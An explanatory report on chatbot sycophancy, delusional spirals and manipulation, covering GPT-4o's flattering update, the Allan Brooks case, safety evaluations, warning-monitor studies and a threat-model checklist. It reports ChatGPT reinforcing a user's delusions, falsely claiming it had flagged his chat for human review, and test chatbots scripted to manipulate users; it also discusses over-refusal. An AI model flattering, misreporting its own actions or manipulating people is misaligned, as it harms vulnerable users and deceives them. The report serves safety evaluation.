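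OpenAI had three other checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

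The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so a more sycophantic model could have done even better in the test.

Only the testers' unease correctly suggested a problem with the model. Still, a company can't hold back every model that feels odd to someone, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out fine. Requiring a few days of targeted testing when testers raise such doubts would be more practical than giving each tester a veto.

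OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, published days later, adds that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This could be a real case of compounding, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no figures for the changes alone and in combination.

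OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to let volunteers try some models early, to announce subtle changes and to offer a choice of personalities.

GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the update. It still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company removed it altogether in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). By then it was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

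### The Allan Brooks conversations

In May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks broke free of them with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

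Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran some of them through classifiers, which are programs that label messages. OpenAI and MIT had built these classifiers to study emotional use of ChatGPT and released them publicly in March 2025. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

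Adler ran the classifiers months afterwards, and OpenAI had not said that it used them on live conversations, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI ignored warnings at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had a tool that could detect the problem, but its results apparently did not reach anyone who could act.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline from ordinary conversations. People often ask chatbots for help with things that give no reason to disagree, so the same classifiers might flag agreement in many harmless chats. OpenAI could check this by running them on a random sample of conversations. If few ordinary conversations are flagged as often as Brooks's was, a rule that counts flags across a whole conversation could have identified his in its first week, leaving two weeks to intervene.

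Other parts of the response, which did not depend on a classifier, also failed. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT claimed to have done so and later said the conversation was "marked for human review". ChatGPT has no way to request such a review. Its claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added this feature.

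Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about ChatGPT's severe psychological effect on him. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. When he objected, they sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A threat model that covers only the chatbot's replies would leave out the support desk, where Brooks went for help.

A false promise to get help is dangerous because the user may stop looking for it elsewhere. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an accurate list of its own features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly. This testing takes relatively little work. Testers could ask Compass in 50 different ways to contact a member of staff and count any claim to have done so as a failure.

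OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### Named risks and measured improvements

The October 2025 update, which OpenAI made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, is the best example of a named risk leading to a better product. Besides the large rise in the emotional reliance score, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rise from 0.273 to 0.926 on a test of replies to people with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI created both tests after it released the August version, then ran them on that version. If the tests had existed earlier, they could have exposed the problem before the release.

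OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement than outside experts found. On the automated tests, bad replies fell by about 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for delusions and mania. The Decoder reports that the experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the experts used a different baseline model, but the experts' results are a reason not to quote the automated scores alone.

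Companies also choose what to publish, and Raicu quotes Adler's warning that they are more inclined to release findings that reflect well on them. An outside test offers some support for OpenAI. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes how researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back.

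The results for 2026 are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests with simulated users in which the company counted violations in every reply instead of only the last. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance but significantly worse on self-harm. A trial with real users found no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the results disagreed.

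The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one kind of test and good results from a user trial. It later promised that such warnings could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The August decision was easier to defend because its trial measured bad replies rather than user satisfaction, and because OpenAI published the disagreement. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of traffic, so a trial has to be very large to detect a moderate rise in bad replies in them.

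A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for users under 18, including those for emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI had built the protections for teenagers into the model's post-training.

Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A business that builds a product on either model writes its own system prompt, so it may not benefit from that change.

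The opposite mistake is to test a model without the app around it and assume that the app behaves the same way. Researchers almost never test the chat apps that most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models' replies in these apps with their replies through the API, the connection that software developers use.

### Whether people must notice manipulation to resist it

A well-behaved model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't protect someone whose chatbot has instructions to steer them. Some researchers have therefore built defences that work on the user's side of the conversation.

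In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a dark pattern. They asked 150 US adults to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five dark patterns twice each. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel warmly but described a cheaper, better-rated one nearby in a single plain sentence.

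| Protection | Steered suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the live warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Half of the unprotected participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning.

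The warning didn't seem to make people notice more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flagging is a doubtful measure of noticing, though, because users have little reason to flag a message that the warning has already marked. Participants' ratings after the tasks are better evidence, and people who had seen the warnings didn't report more manipulation than the other participants. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

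Participants who noticed a manipulative pattern also didn't always resist it. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern, at 14%, yet followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. Some of the suggestions may have been good, so following one doesn't necessarily mean the manipulation succeeded.

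*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with more detailed warnings. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. This group then saw a label on each manipulative reply and could click to see the tactic and the aim behind it. The warned group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without warnings, a reduction of 78%.

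These participants did notice the manipulation, since they rated the advice as more biased than the other group did. But fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance at all. Together, the two experiments suggest that a warning can protect people whether or not they become more aware of manipulation, and even if they don't argue back.

The 78% figure assumes perfect detection, because the labels came from the chatbot's secret plan, which a real user's software could never access. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their classifier agreed with human readers barely more than chance would predict. The two human readers agreed only moderately with each other.

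The dog relied on a real detector, which made mistakes. In the group with dismissible warnings, it barked on average at four of the 18 turns that had no scripted dark pattern and missed about one of the ten that had one. Judged against the script, about a third of its barks were therefore false alarms, even though more than a third of the turns were meant to be manipulative. Manipulative turns are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so most barks would be false alarms and users might learn to ignore the dog. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat, although varying the warnings' appearance slows this decline.

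### Explanations, forced reflection and breaks

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Compass could meet that condition by showing the total cost of two loans side by side, but not by giving three paragraphs on why it recommends one of them.

Forced reflection makes people commit to a view or write something before they can continue. It has reduced over-reliance in some one-off decisions, but three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In the Watchdog experiment, requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, though the difference between the two kinds of live warning could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues recommend stepping in only when a user's behaviour suggests over-reliance.

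Break reminders have the least evidence behind them, even though California already requires them for minors on companion apps. In the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists them among its protections for teenagers but reports no test of whether they change what teenagers do.

A break may also fail to end a delusional spiral. If the user returns to the same conversation, the chatbot's earlier messages can still influence its next ones, as in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied. Adler suggests nudging people to start a new chat, which would remove those messages, though the chatbot's memory could still bring the delusion back. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is another reason to prefer a new chat. A company could test this by randomly giving heavy users a break reminder, a suggestion to start a new chat, or neither,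 and comparing their next conversations.

### What the safeguards cost

The easiest way to stop a model from giving bad replies is to make it refuse more often, so a test that counts only bad replies rewards over-refusal. Companies can avoid this by testing harmless requests too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Safety and helpfulness can therefore improve together, but a good score on one doesn't guarantee the other. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests, yet they got worse at some conversations about self-harm.

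A model that becomes less sycophantic can also become colder. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies (too discouraging, dismissive or moralising). Someone asking about a business plan might not mind such a reply, but a lonely person could take the same tone as a rejection. One psychologist thought the client in Iftikhar and colleagues' study would react this way. Teams that reduce sycophancy should therefore measure coldness too, and look separately at conversations with people in distress.

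Warnings may also put people off good advice. The Watchdog experiment's main result covers only steered suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the barking made people reject sound ones. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. The researchers can't attribute this to the warnings, because by then everyone had learned that the chatbot had manipulated them. However, belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had seen the warnings. That wariness is useful with a dishonest chatbot, but it could lead people to reject good advice from an honest one.

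Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because a monitor has to read every message. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A monitor's data could also show which users are easiest to steer, which a dishonest advertiser would want to know. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want such monitors to run on the user's device, but their prototype sent the conversations to a server that the researchers ran.

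A monitor that keeps everything on the device can warn a user, but it can't involve company staff. Brooks needed a person to read his conversations. A reasonable compromise is to run routine warnings on the device and let staff read a conversation only when the user asks for help or the signs of danger are severe. The company should tell users about this rule before they start using the service.

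### A checklist for judging someone else's threat model

1. Can a test for each named risk stop a release? OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.
2. Would the user trial look good even if the harm occurred? People liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.
3. Has anyone tested the changes together? OpenAI had found each part of that update beneficial separately.
4. When two tests disagree, does a rule written in advance decide what happens? GPT-5.6 Sol went out with a worse score on self-harm and the disagreement unexplained.
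5. Who receives an alarm, and what must they do? The classifiers that could have flagged Brooks's conversation were apparently connected to nobody.
6. Can a user who has come to harm reach a person with the power to act? Brooks got instructions for changing his name in the settings.
7. Do the tests cover the product that people use? Anthropic's main fix for replies about self-harm was in the system prompt of its own chat service.
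8. Has anyone tested the safeguard with realistic mistakes? The 78% reduction in belief change depended on a detector that was never wrong.
9. Does the team measure what the safeguard costs? Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but slightly more dismissive, which a test for sycophancy alone would have missed.
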